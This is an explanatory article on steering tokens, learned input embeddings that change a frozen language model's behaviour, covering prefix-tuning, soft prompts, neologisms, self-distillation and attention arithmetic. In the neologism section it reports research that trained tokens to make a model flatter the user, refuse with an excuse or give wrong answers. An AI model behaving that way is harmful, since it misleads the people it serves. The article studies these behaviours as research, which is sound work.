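# Steering tokens: learned, composable input tokens that change a language model's behaviour without retraining it

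## What are steering tokens, and where did the idea come from?

A steering token is a list of numbers that developers train and then insert among the words of a prompt to make a language model behave in a chosen way. One such token makes a model answer in French, and a pair of them can make it refuse questions about betting. Training changes only the token, not the model's weights, which are the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. A single copy of the model can therefore serve one user with the token and the next user without it.

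Most of the research dates from 2025 and 2026, though it builds on older ideas. It mostly uses open models of 3 to 14 billion weights, much smaller than the leading commercial systems.

### What happens to a prompt

A language model processes text as tokens, which may be whole common words or fragments of rarer ones. Its vocabulary is the full list of these tokens. The model in *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) has a vocabulary of roughly 250,000 tokens, about four times as many as comparable models of the time. For each token in the vocabulary, a model stores an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights, each embedding has 4,096 numbers. To process a prompt, the program first replaces each token with its embedding, which turns the prompt into a table of numbers with one row per token.

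The table then passes through a stack of layers, 48 of them in CTRL. Within each layer an operation called attention mixes into every row some information from the rows before it, and a further operation transforms each row separately. From the last row that leaves the final layer, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called the softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

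$$p_i = \frac{\exp(s_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j/T)}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, which sharpens the distribution when it is low and flattens it when it is high. In an example from Keskar and colleagues, a prompt asks for the capital of Australia, and a well-trained model gives Canberra the highest probability but leaves some for Melbourne, Sydney and Perth. The program picks one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again for the next one. Any steering method, whether a written instruction or a trained vector, has to work by shifting these probabilities.

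The weights get their values through gradient descent. A training program compares the model's output with the desired output, calculates whether a small increase in each adjustable number would raise or lower the error, and adjusts each one slightly to reduce it. The program repeats this many thousands of times. Freezing a model means keeping its weights fixed during this process. The error calculation still runs back through every layer to the input, but the program changes only the numbers that the developer has added there.

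### One question with one added row

In *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) illustrate their method with the question "Why can't penguins fly?" Suppose a developer wants the answer in French and has already trained a French token.

The program splits the question into tokens and looks up their embeddings, which form the rows of a table $\mathbf{E}_x$. It then appends the trained vector $\mathbf{e}_{\text{French}}$, which has the same length as the other rows. This vector need not match the embedding of any word in the vocabulary, so a user could not type it. The frozen layers process the enlarged table $[\mathbf{E}_x, \mathbf{e}_{\text{French}}]$ as they would any other, and attention carries information from the added row to the positions after it. This changes the scores for the first word of the answer. An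 English question would ordinarily favour an English opening such as "Penguins", but with the extra row a French opening such as "Les" scores higher. The program appends "Les" and runs the model again with the French row still in the table, so the row also affects every later word.

Training must find numbers for that row that have the same effect as the written instruction "Answer in French". Radevski and colleagues use the model's own response to the instruction as the target. They note that this requires access to the model's gradients. In practice, that rules out models that developers can reach only through a text interface.

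### From control codes to composable tokens

CTRL, which Salesforce Research released in 2019, is an early example of steering by special tokens. The researchers trained a model of 1.63 billion weights from scratch on 140 gigabytes of text, and began each training sequence with a control code naming its source. Given the opening words "A knife", the model wrote a scene of terror after the code for horror stories and a satisfied customer's review of a kitchen tool after the code for product reviews. *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019) gives the number of codes as around 50. Some could be combined. For example, joining the code for a dieting forum to the codes for translation between English and German produced coherent text over several translated lines. But the codes worked only because the whole model had been trained with them, which took about two weeks on 256 processor cores, and adding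 a new code required further training.

In *Prefix-Tuning*, Li and Liang (2021) left the model unchanged and searched for an input that would make it perform a task. In ordinary prompting, putting "Barack" in front makes the model much more likely to produce "Obama". They reasoned that a suitable context might bring about a whole task in the same way, and that it need not consist of real words. So they used gradient descent to train a short prefix of "virtual tokens", adjusting about 0.1 per cent as many numbers as the model contains. This did about as well as retraining the full model at turning data tables into sentences. It did somewhat worse at summarising news articles, scoring 35.05 against 37.25 on ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary. The prefix also set the model's internal states at every layer, so it was more than an input.

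In the same year, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) simplified the method in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* by changing only the model's input. They placed a few trainable embeddings before the embedded text and froze everything else. These embeddings, which need not match any real word, form a soft prompt. For the largest version of Google's T5 model, a five-token soft prompt contains 20,480 numbers, while a retrained copy of the model contains 11 billion. On SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, soft prompts performed worse than full retraining in small models but matched it in the largest. Most of the smaller models also needed more than one trained token to do well, while the largest gave strong results with just one. Any method that uses one vector per behaviour depends on a single vector being similarly effective in current models.

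A soft prompt still needs its own data and training run for every task. Mu, Li and Goodman (2023) avoided this in *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens* by training the language model itself to compress instructions. They inserted a "gist" token between the instruction and the rest of the input, and blocked attention from everything after the gist token to everything before it. Information about the instruction could then reach the answer only through the gist token, so the model learned to store it there. The method shortened prompts by a factor of up to 26 and cut the arithmetic by up to 40 per cent, but it reduced running time by only 4.2 per cent. On instructions that were new to the model, ChatGPT judged the answers of the compressing LLaMA-7B better than those of an uncompressed control in 49.7 per cent of comparisons, practically a tie. On a harder set of instructions written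 by people, the share dropped to 45.8 per cent.

Gist tokens required a change to the model's weights. Like control codes, and the refusal tokens and magic tokens of some safety research, they belong to a model that its makers trained to respond to them. A steering token is instead learned for a finished model, whose weights stay fixed. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, point out that if training changes only the embedding of a new word, a prompt without that word gets exactly the output of the original model. Retraining the weights gives no such guarantee. A soft prompt is placed before every input, whereas users can write these new words, or neologisms, anywhere in an ordinary sentence, for instance in place of "ensure" in a request for an answer of at least 600 words.

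In 2026, researchers turned to combining tokens. In *MOSAIC*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) store each safety rule in a few control tokens before the prompt, so that an operator can switch on several rules for one group of users and none for another. Radevski and colleagues place one token per behaviour after the prompt, with a separately trained composition token between the behaviour tokens. *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (2026) describes soft prompts that developers train separately and then join end to end.

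Judged by mechanism alone, a steering token is a soft prompt of length one. Radevski and colleagues accept "postfix tuning" as an accurate description of the mechanism. They also argue that soft prompts typically add trained numbers in every layer, but that describes prefix-tuning, not the input-only method of Lester and colleagues. The better claim to novelty, which Radevski and colleagues emphasise most, is that a composition token trained on some pairs of behaviours also works for combinations it wasn't trained on.

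### Other methods, and other uses of the name

Besides written instructions, there are two main alternatives to steering tokens. One is activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its internal states, the rows of numbers that pass from layer to layer, while it runs. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) explains that a common way to construct the vector is to average those states over two contrasting groups of examples and compare the averages.

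An adapter is a small set of extra trained weights attached to the layers of a frozen model. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, trains pairs of thin matrices and adds the product of each pair to a layer's existing weights.

The vocabulary of the field invites a confusion here. In several papers of 2026, "token-level steering" means activation steering that acts at some positions in the text and skips others. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, write it as

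$$\tilde{h}_t = h_t + m_t\,\alpha\,v$$

where $h_t$ is the internal state at position $t$, $v$ the direction of the push, $\alpha$ its strength and $m_t$ a switch that is either 1 or 0. Their concern is which positions deserve the push when only a fixed share of them may get it. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) sets the switch at random for each position. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) compares four placements from earlier research: all the prompt's tokens, its last token only, all the output tokens, or everything. None of this involves a trained input embedding. Even "steering token" has a namesake, since in *Guided-RLVR* (2026) the term covers ordinary words such as "Wait" and "Therefore", which a controller injects into a model's reasoning.

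### How small the tokens are

Peng and colleagues compared methods for making two Llama models refuse requests in certain categories, such as alcohol or betting, and counted how many numbers each method adds.

| What carries the rule | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Two control tokens, per category | 8,200 | 6,100 |
| Five control tokens, per category | 20,500 | 15,400 |
| Written instruction, per category | 400,000 | 300,000 |
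| LoRA adapter, in total | 33.6 million | 18.4 million |

For the larger model, the adapter is about 4,100 times the size of a pair of tokens. That ratio overstates the tokens' advantage a little, because each category needs another pair while the adapter stays the same size. With all five categories that Peng and colleagues used, the pairs hold about 41,000 numbers, and the adapter is about 820 times larger. The entry for a written instruction corresponds to roughly a hundred tokens of text, so a pair of trained tokens also takes up far less of the input.

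These savings are in storage. The whole 8-billion-weight model must still sit in memory and run, and training time falls by much less than the counts suggest, because the error calculation still passes through every layer. In Li and Liang's timings, one pass through 22,000 examples took 0.2 hours when training a prefix and about 0.3 hours when retraining the whole model.

Radevski and colleagues also argue from the number of combinations. If users can switch on any mixture of $N$ behaviours, there are $2^N$ mixtures, and a developer who retrained the model for each would need $2^N$ training runs. The fifteen behaviours in their experiments have 32,768 subsets, but steering tokens use only 16 vectors, one for each behaviour and one for the composition token.

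The larger figure is inflated, since most of those subsets are impossible to satisfy. An answer cannot be in French and German at once, or all in capitals and all in lower case. If users take at most one option from each category, the five languages, four length bands and three styles of lettering allow 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 mixtures, counting "none" as an option, and the rules on the number of sentences raise the total to a few hundred. A developer doesn't need a separate training run for each mixture, which would still be far too many. They can train fifteen adapters and merge the ones that a user asks for, or write the instructions into the prompt and train nothing. Compared with those alternatives, the low count of 16 vectors is useful only if they also produce the right behaviour in mixtures that were not part of their training.

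## How is a token trained to carry one behaviour?

A composition token can only join behaviour tokens that already work on their own. Training a behaviour token requires a target for the frozen model's output. Radevski and colleagues use the model's own response to a written instruction. Other researchers have taken targets from pairs of good and bad answers, the text of a long prompt, or definitions of a concept. The choice of target affects what the trained token can do.

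### Self-distillation

In self-distillation, one frozen model serves as both teacher and student. As the teacher, it receives a question and a written instruction, such as "Why can't penguins fly? Answer in French." As the student, it receives the question and the trainable vector. In both roles, it then processes the same French answer and computes a probability for every possible next word at each position. The training program measures how much the student's probabilities differ from the teacher's and changes the vector to reduce the difference.

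Radevski and colleagues measure this distance with the KL divergence. If $p_i$ is the teacher's probability for word $i$ and $q_i$ is the student's, the loss at one position is

$$\mathcal{L} = T^2 \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The sum is zero when the two distributions are identical. Because $p_i$ multiplies each term, the loss is large mainly when the student gives a low probability to a word that has a high probability under the teacher. $T$ is the softmax temperature, which Radevski and colleagues set to 10 for both the teacher and the student during training.

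In an invented example, the vocabulary has three words, any of which could begin the answer about penguins. The teacher's prompt includes the instruction to use French, while the student's vector is still untrained.

| First word | Teacher's score | Student's score | $p$ and $q$ at $T=1$ | $p$ and $q$ at $T=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Les | 5 | 2 | 0.876 and 0.114 | 0.412 and 0.320 |
| Parce | 3 | 1 | 0.118 and 0.042 | 0.338 and 0.289 |
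| Penguins | 0 | 4 | 0.006 and 0.844 | 0.250 and 0.391 |

At a temperature of 1, the three terms of the sum are 1.784, 0.123 and −0.029, so the KL divergence is about 1.88. At a temperature of 10, the terms are 0.105, 0.052 and −0.112. They add up to 0.045, and multiplying by $T^2 = 100$ gives a loss of about 4.5.

The temperature also changes how much each word counts in training. Differentiating the loss shows that each training step pushes the student's score for word $i$ upwards with a strength of $T(p_i - q_i)$. At a temperature of 1, the push is 0.76 for "Les" and only 0.08 for "Parce", although "Parce" is a good opening that the teacher would choose about one time in eight. At a temperature of 10, the pushes are about 0.9 and 0.5, so the push for "Parce" rises from about a tenth of the push for "Les" to about half. The factor $T^2$ keeps the pushes at a useful size. Without it, the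 pushes at a temperature of 10 would be a hundred times smaller.

Radevski and colleagues chose the high temperature so that the student would match the whole distribution and not just its peak. The effect is much stronger in a real vocabulary than in the example. If one word scores 20 and 100,000 others score 0, the leading word's probability is more than 99.9 per cent at a temperature of 1, but less than 0.01 per cent at a temperature of 10. Training at the higher temperature comes close to matching the teacher's raw scores across the vocabulary, including those for thousands of words that would never appear in the answer. This may help, because the scores of unlikely words also contain information about the instruction. But Radevski and colleagues report no comparison with a lower temperature, so the benefit is an assumption.

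### Examples, wordings and starting point

The questions came from Smoltalk, a public collection of instructions and dialogues. Qwen3-30B, a model several times the size of the one being steered, removed any demands about the form of the answer, such as a request for five sentences, and then wrote 50,000 answers for each of the fifteen behaviours. The term "self-distillation" is therefore accurate for the probabilities, which come from the model being steered, but not for the sentences.

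Teacher and student both continue a text that already obeys the instruction, which affects where in the answer the training signal comes from. After a few words of French, nearly any model will continue in French with or without a token, so the signal for a language token probably comes mostly from the opening of each answer. For a token that limits answers to 50 words, the signal is more likely to come from near the end, where the model has to stop.

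A token trained against one fixed sentence might pick up quirks of its wording. Radevski and colleagues therefore wrote ten versions of each instruction, such as "Respond in French" and "Give your response in French", and drew one at random for each example. Because the student has the same vector each time, it cannot match all ten teachers at once. The distribution with the lowest average KL divergence from all ten is their mean, so one oddly worded instruction has little influence on the result.

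Radevski and colleagues start each behaviour token's vector at the mean of the embeddings of the words in its instruction, so training begins at a point already related to the behaviour. They compare different starting points only for the composition token, and don't show how much this choice helps the behaviour tokens.

They then used programs to check how often the answers obeyed a single instruction on language, length, lettering or number of sentences. The table gives the percentage of correct answers across all fifteen behaviours, each with a stated uncertainty of up to 0.2 points.

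| Model | Written instruction | Steering token | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-3B | 92.0 | 93.4 | 95.5 |
| Llama3-8B | 90.4 | 91.1 | 94.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 93.2 | 92.7 | 93.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.7 | 92.0 | 91.5 |

For a single behaviour, a trained token works about as well as a written instruction. It does clearly better on the smaller Llama model and slightly worse on the smaller Qwen model. In self-distillation, a tie is close to the best possible result, because the loss reaches zero when the student reproduces the teacher's probabilities, including its mistakes. The small gains on Llama may come from averaging over wordings. Some of the ten instructions are probably less effective than others, and a token trained on their mean avoids the worst of them.

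Four behaviours were harder than the rest for every model: German, title case, answers of 70 to 90 words and answers of three sentences. The tokens reached 80.6 to 89.6 per cent on these four and 93.4 to 96.1 per cent on the other eleven.

A short sentence can describe each of the fifteen behaviours. The teacher can be a different model, and some safety research uses a safer one. But the teacher must already show the behaviour, so self-distillation cannot train a token for a behaviour that no instruction produces.

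### Learning from chosen and rejected answers

Examples can define a behaviour that is hard to put into words. In the position paper that proposed neologism learning, Hewitt and colleagues defined new words for human notions of length and variety in a model's output. They did this with preference data, which marks one answer as better than another. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) tested the method in more depth on Gemma-3-4B-IT, an open Google model with 4 billion weights.

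Each training example has a prompt, a chosen answer that shows the behaviour and a rejected answer that doesn't. The prompt is a question followed by a sentence containing the new word, such as "Give me a ~flattery answer", where "~flattery" has its own embedding. For the chosen answers, the researchers asked a stronger model to show each behaviour, such as flattering the user, refusing with an excuse or writing at great length. The rejected answers represent what Gemma does by default. The researchers used 700 questions with three samples each, which gives 2,100 examples per word, far fewer than the 50,000 per token in self-distillation.

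They started each embedding from an existing word unrelated to the behaviour, using "accurate" for the three words about length and "single" for the other four. Radevski and colleagues did the opposite. Starting from an unrelated word makes it easier to attribute the new word's later effect to training rather than to its starting point.

Hewitt and colleagues got better results from a preference loss called APO-up, which uses both the chosen and the rejected answer, than from a loss that only raises the probability of the chosen answer. APO-up modifies an older preference loss, direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO rewards any widening of the gap between the two answers, so training can lower the probability of both, provided that the rejected one falls further. APO-up adds a term that pushes the chosen answer's probability above its original level. Hewitt and colleagues attribute APO-up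 to *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which adds terms that fix the direction in which each probability should move. That paper studies two versions, APO-zero and APO-down, and notes that others are possible.

The formula for APO-up, as Hewitt and colleagues print it, appears to contain an error. Let $a$ be the logarithm of the chosen answer's probability divided by the rejected answer's, as the model computes them during training. Let $b$ be the same quantity before training. With $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, $\beta$ a scaling constant and $r_c$ the change in the log-probability of the chosen answer, multiplied by $\beta$, the printed loss is

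$$-\ln \sigma\big(\beta(a + b)\big) - \ln \sigma(r_c)$$

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues define an answer's reward as its change since the start of training. They subtract the rejected answer's reward from the chosen one's, which gives $\beta(a - b)$.

The plus sign would change how strongly and for how long the first term pushes $a$ upwards, but it would not reverse the push, because $b$ is a constant. In the original version, the strength of the push is $\sigma(-\beta(a-b))$, which starts at one half because $a$ equals $b$ at first. Suppose that the rejected answer is initially $e^{20}$ times as probable as the chosen one, so that $b = -20$. This is plausible for long texts when the rejected answer is the model's default. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value D'Oosterlinck and colleagues used, the printed version starts at a strength of 0.98 and would fall to one half only once the chosen answer had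 become $e^{20}$ times as probable as the rejected one. A misprint seems the most likely explanation, but one could not tell from the published results whether the program had the same sign.

Hewitt and colleagues tested each word on 100 new questions and calculated how far it moved Gemma's responses from their default towards the training examples, as a percentage of the gap between them. A score of 0 per cent means the word changed nothing, and a score above 100 per cent means it moved the responses past the examples. The scores for flattery, refusals and wrong answers are based on a language model's rating of each response from 1 to 10.

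| Behaviour | Gemma's default | Training examples | Gap closed with APO-up | Gap closed with the simple loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer | 778 words | 1,512 words | 36% | 4% |
| Short answer | 787 words | 90 words | 105% | 103% |
| Single sentence | 42.9 sentences | 1.2 sentences | 98% | 99% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 0.3% of words | 9.0% of words | 103% | 30% |
| Flattery | 1.6 | 8.5 | 103% | 65% |
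| Refusal | 1.3 | 9.1 | 95% | 79% |
| Wrong answer | 1.3 | 7.6 | 103% | 110% |
| Average | | | 92% | 70% |

The average is 92 per cent, but six of the seven words close almost the whole gap, while the word for long answers closes about a third of it, which means answers of roughly 1,040 words.

The shortfall may be due to Gemma as much as to the token. Hewitt and colleagues also prompted the model with a paragraph of ordinary English, based on its own description of the word, that called for exhaustive detail and digressions. This prompt closed 39 per cent of the gap. The examples came from a stronger model, and Gemma, with 4 billion weights, may be unable to write a 1,500-word answer however it is prompted. Radevski and colleagues' longest length band ends at 120 words, so their results do not help answer this question.

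Work by D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggests that the training pairs may teach the new word more than the intended behaviour. They trained a Llama model on two sets of preferences in which a stronger model, GPT-4-turbo, supplied the better answer. In one set it made small corrections to Llama's own answer, and in the other it wrote a new answer from scratch. With the same loss function, APO-zero, the best result on a test of general ability was a gain of 7.65 points for the small corrections and a drop of 1.70 points for the new answers. Their explanation is that training on preferences reinforces any difference between the two answers, relevant or not. Hewitt and colleagues' flattering answers differ from Gemma's default answers in who wrote them as well as in flattery, so the new word could learn some of both differences. Training a single embedding leaves less room for such side effects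 than training all the weights, as D'Oosterlinck and colleagues did, but the scores in the table would not detect them.

### More specific concepts

In a further experiment, Hewitt and colleagues avoided the difference in authorship by having Gemma itself write both kinds of answer, with and without a written description of a concept. They picked five concepts at random from AxBench, a benchmark for steering language models towards narrow concepts such as "references to islands and geographical locations". They then trained a new word to replace the description. This is close to self-distillation, except that training uses the teacher's finished text instead of its probabilities.

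Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored each answer from 0 to 2 on each of the presence of the concept, fluency and following the user's request. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these three scores, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

| Concept | New word | Written description | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Islands and places | 1.89 | 1.92 | 0.40 |
| Forms of the word "write" | 1.78 | 1.76 | 0.00 |
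| Payments and salaries | 1.54 | 1.72 | 0.12 |
| Streams | 1.91 | 1.89 | 0.01 |
| Images and data types | 1.82 | 1.81 | 0.00 |

Four of the five words match the written description. The word for payments gets the top score for bringing up its concept but only 1.56 for following the request, so it seems to make the model neglect part of what the user asked for. Five concepts are too few to tell how common this is.

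These results are consistent with the single-behaviour figures of Radevski and colleagues, in that a trained vector generally matches a written description where the description works. The case for learning from examples is stronger when no good description exists. Hewitt and colleagues also trained a word for answers to which a stronger model assigns a higher probability. They trained it jointly with two simpler words.

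### Sentence frames and oversized embeddings

A neologism has to work in more than the one sentence used to train it. When Hewitt and colleagues trained five of their words only in the frame "Give me a ~concept answer", the words closed 101 per cent of the gap in that frame but 75 per cent in other phrasings, such as "Answer in a ~concept manner". They then trained new versions for about ten times as many steps, using ten frames and six negated ones, such as "Give me a not ~concept answer", in which they swapped the chosen and rejected answers. The new versions closed 96 per cent of the gap in other phrasings. Radevski and colleagues' use of ten wordings is roughly similar, except that it varies the teacher's prompt rather than the student's.

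Hewitt and colleagues noticed another problem. Training could make the norm of a new embedding, meaning its length as a vector, unusually large:

$$\lVert \mathbf{e} \rVert = \sqrt{e_1^2 + e_2^2 + \dots + e_d^2}$$

They worried about how such a vector would behave in the model more generally. One reason for concern is that each layer adds its result to the row of numbers it receives. If that row starts out very large, these additions change it relatively little, so the surrounding sentence may have less effect on what the token does.

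As a remedy they added a hinge loss to the training objective:

$$0.1 \times \max(\lVert \mathbf{e} \rVert - 1,\ 0)$$

This term is zero when the embedding's norm is at most 1 and rises linearly above that, so it limits the embedding's size but not its direction. It helped somewhat, raising the score for words trained on many frames from 94 to 106 per cent in the original frame and from 96 to 105 per cent in other phrasings. The word for frequent use of "like" gained most, rising from 62 to 116 per cent in the original frame.

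The hinge loss lowered the average from 76 to 54 per cent on prompts that asked for two concepts at once. Hewitt and colleagues don't explain the drop. Some of the large norms may have been useful, since a longer vector may keep more of its effect when the prompt contains a second one. Across all kinds of prompt, the hinge loss raised the average only from 86 to 89 per cent, so large norms were not the main obstacle to good steering.

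### One token for a whole system prompt

Commercial applications usually begin every conversation with a system prompt, which sets out the model's role, its style and what it may do. It can contain dozens of rules, but a typical question involves only a few, so a token trained only by comparing answers would get little training on the rest.

*Learning a Single Token to Replace Long System Prompts in LLMs* (2025) addresses this by training one embedding on two objectives together. The distillation objective, as in Radevski and colleagues' method, trains the token to make the model behave as it does with the full prompt. The reconstruction objective trains the token to make the frozen model write out that prompt. Reconstruction lets every sentence of the prompt influence the vector, even a rule that none of the training questions involve. The method needs no labelled data and no separate model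 to encode the text, and the paper reports that the model keeps to the original prompt's role, style and task constraints.

A single vector can hold a lot of text. In *Concept Tokens*, Sastre and Rosá (2026) describe two earlier studies, one of them their own, in which researchers optimised one embedding until a frozen model reproduced a long passage from it word for word. The title of the other study, by Kuratov and colleagues, gives the length as 1,568 tokens. But a model can recite a rule without obeying it, so the system-prompt token also needs the distillation objective.

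### Learning from definitions

Sastre and Rosá train on texts that define a concept, rather than on answers or instructions. They replace every mention of the concept's name with a new token and adjust only that token's embedding so that the frozen model predicts the texts as well as possible. The loss is the negative log-probability of each next word, which developers also use to pretrain language models.

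The number of definitions matters because, with only one text and the token at its start, the embedding could memorise that text. With several definitions, the same token has to help predict different and sometimes incompatible continuations. Sastre and Rosá hypothesise that the embedding that works best across all of them best captures the concept.

The researchers tested this on a version of Llama 3.1 8B compressed to save memory. For the concept of hallucinations (plausible but false statements by a language model), GPT-5 wrote 20 paragraphs containing the word 102 times. They then put the trained token into the system prompt after either "Generate" or "Do not generate", and asked the model 1,000 factual questions without any reference material. Another language model sorted the answers, and its judgements agreed well with people's on a sample of 100.

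| System prompt | Correct | Hallucinated | No answer | Correct among attempted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 25.1% | 28.7% | 46.2% | 46.7% |
| "Do not generate" and the token | 17.6% | 21.9% | 60.5% | 44.6% |
| "Generate" and the token | 16.5% | 31.2% | 52.3% | 34.6% |
| "Do not generate hallucinations" | 15.5% | 19.1% | 65.4% | 44.8% |
| The same, with all definitions in the prompt | 17.5% | 21.6% | 60.9% | 44.8% |

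Negating and asserting the token both changed the model's answers, but neither had the effect a developer would want. Negating it reduced false answers by making the model decline more questions, including many it would otherwise have got right, and accuracy on the questions it attempted fell slightly. Asserting it raised the rate of false answers by only 2.5 points, a small change for a test of this size, although accuracy on attempted questions fell by 12 points. The negated token performed almost exactly like the 20 paragraphs it was trained on. The ordinary word "hallucinations", which requires no training, produced still fewer false answers but also more refusals.

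The token did better on recasting, a technique in which a language teacher corrects a pupil by repeating the sentence in its proper form. When the prompt simply asked the model to use recasting on 215 faulty answers by pupils, it recast 17 per cent of them and corrected most of the rest explicitly. With a token trained on eight definitions, it recast 62 per cent, compared with 23 per cent when the prompt didn't mention correction. With the full definitions in the prompt, it recast 94 per cent, but it also corrected 90 per cent of the answers that contained no mistake, compared with 54 per cent with the token. The token also interfered less with other instructions. The prompt asked for a follow-up question each time, and the model included one in 98 per cent of its replies with the token and in 63 per cent with the definitions.

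In a last experiment, Sastre and Rosá tested whether definitions can also teach a model new facts. They trained one token on the Wikipedia article about the Eiffel Tower and another on a 35-page invented article about an "Austral Tower" in Montevideo. With the Eiffel Tower token, the model answered questions about the architect and location correctly. With the Austral Tower token, it treated the tower as a famous landmark associated with Uruguay and could make jokes and analogies about it, but it often invented dates, names and heights. The comparison used only ten prompts per tower, but it suggests that training on definitions works mainly by finding a vector that activates what the model has already learned. That would also explain why this method needs only a few pages of text, while self-distillation used 50,000 examples.

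## What does a learned token do inside the model, and can people read it?

Training may mostly find a vector that activates what a model has already learned. A short calculation for a single attention head shows how one extra row of numbers can do that. Each layer has several of these heads, which carry out attention using their own fixed matrices.

### One extra row in one attention head

A head multiplies every row of its input by three matrices to get three vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update row $i$, it compares that row's query $q_i$ with the key $k_j$ of each row $j$. The softmax turns the resulting scores into weights, and the head adds up the values $v_j$ in proportion to these weights:

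$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_r \exp(s_{ir})}, \qquad t_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in a key, and $t_i$ is the head's output for row $i$.

Now a developer adds a steering token with key $k_*$ and value $v_*$. The other rows keep their scores, but the denominator gains one term. The token therefore receives the weight

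$$a_i = \frac{\exp(s_{i*})}{\exp(s_{i*}) + \sum_r \exp(s_{ir})}$$

and every other weight shrinks by the same factor, from $A_{ij}$ to $(1-a_i)A_{ij}$. The new output is

$$t_i' = (1-a_i)\,t_i + a_i\,v_*$$

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, derive this formula and conclude that an added vector cannot change the relative weights a head gives the other rows, and can pull the output only towards the fixed vector $v_*$. They confirm both conclusions in the first layer of LLaMA.

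In an invented example, a head processes three words of the penguin question, and each value has two entries.

| Row | Score | Weight without the token | Weight with the token | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 1 | 0.245 | 0.147 | (1, 0) |
| penguins | 2 | 0.665 | 0.399 | (0, 2) |
| fly | 0 | 0.090 | 0.054 | (2, 2) |
| Steering token | 2 | | 0.399 | (4, −1) |

Without the token, the output is (0.42, 1.51). With it, the output is 0.6 × (0.42, 1.51) + 0.4 × (4, −1), or about (1.85, 0.51). "Penguins" has 2.7 times the weight of "Why" in both cases. If the token's score were 0 instead of 2, its weight would be only 0.08 and the output would be (0.72, 1.30). With either score, the token moves the output toward (4, −1), but how far depends on how well the token's key matches the query.

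Training therefore has to give the vector a key that attracts attention at the right moments and a value that points in a useful direction. Petrov and colleagues suspect that these two aims compete. In their experiments with longer prefixes, the split of attention among the added vectors hardly changed between inputs, so the vectors acted almost like a single one.

Long prompts weaken the token's effect. If the prompt were a thousand times as long with the same mix of scores, the token's weight would fall from 40 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent. Its score would have to rise from 2 to about 8.9 to keep the weight at 40 per cent. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) makes the same point about prefixes that are short relative to the input. Real attention heads often concentrate their weight on a few rows, which would make the loss smaller.

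The token's weight can get very close to zero but never reach it, because an exponential is always positive, so even an untrained token disturbs the model slightly. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a technical report written with the help of an AI model, likewise classifies prefix-tuning as a method that does not start from the unmodified model.

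### Before or after the prompt

Because a row can draw only on itself and on earlier rows, the position of a steering token determines what it can affect.

If the token comes after "Why can't penguins fly?", it doesn't change the question's rows in any layer. It affects only its own row and the rows that follow, including the whole answer. If it comes before the question, each of the question's rows can use information from it in every layer, so the model may encode "penguins" differently.

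A token at the front cannot draw on the question, so its row in each layer is the same whatever the user asks. If the token is at the end, its row combines the trained vector with information from the prompt from the second layer onwards, so the value $v_*$ can vary from one question to the next.

| | Token before the prompt | Token after the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding of the prompt | Can change | Stays the same |
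| Token's row in later layers | Same for every prompt | Depends on the prompt |
| Switching to another token | Model must process the prompt again | Model can reuse its work on the prompt |

Peng and colleagues put their control tokens before the prompt, Radevski and colleagues put their steering tokens after it, and neologisms can go in either place.

In their work on prefix-tuning, Li and Liang found that vectors trained between the input and the output did worse than a prefix. One likely reason is that vectors in the middle cannot affect how the model encodes the input. But Li and Liang set these vectors directly in every layer, so the vectors could not take in anything from the input, whereas a steering token placed after the input can. So the result doesn't show that steering tokens work better before the input, and Radevski and colleagues report no comparison of the two positions.

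### What a token cannot do

A single trained vector can produce a wider range of outputs than a single ordinary token. If a model always picks the most probable next token, changing one ordinary token in its input can produce at most one text for each token in the vocabulary. Petrov and colleagues found 24,426 different continuations when they prompted LLaMA-7B with each of its 32,000 tokens. When they varied one vector freely, they found 46,812 different continuations of ten tokens, and their search was not exhaustive.

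They also prove that there is a transformer in which one vector can produce any text up to a fixed length, and another in which one vector sets the answer to every one-token question. In both, the vector is a lookup table, and the researchers designed the weights to read from it. Ordinary language models do not have such weights, so we can conclude little about them from these theorems.

Being unable to change the proportions limits what a prefix can do in a model with ordinary trained weights. Petrov and colleagues tested this by training small transformers on sequences of digits, freezing the weights, and then training a prefix for another task.

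| What the model first learned | What the prefix had to bring about | Accuracy with the prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting in ascending order | Sorting in descending order | 0% |
| Four tasks at random: sorting up, sorting down, adding 1, adding 2 | One of the four tasks | 90–98% |
| The same four tasks | Sorting up and then adding 1 | 93% |
| The same four tasks | Replacing each digit with the number of times it occurs | 1% |

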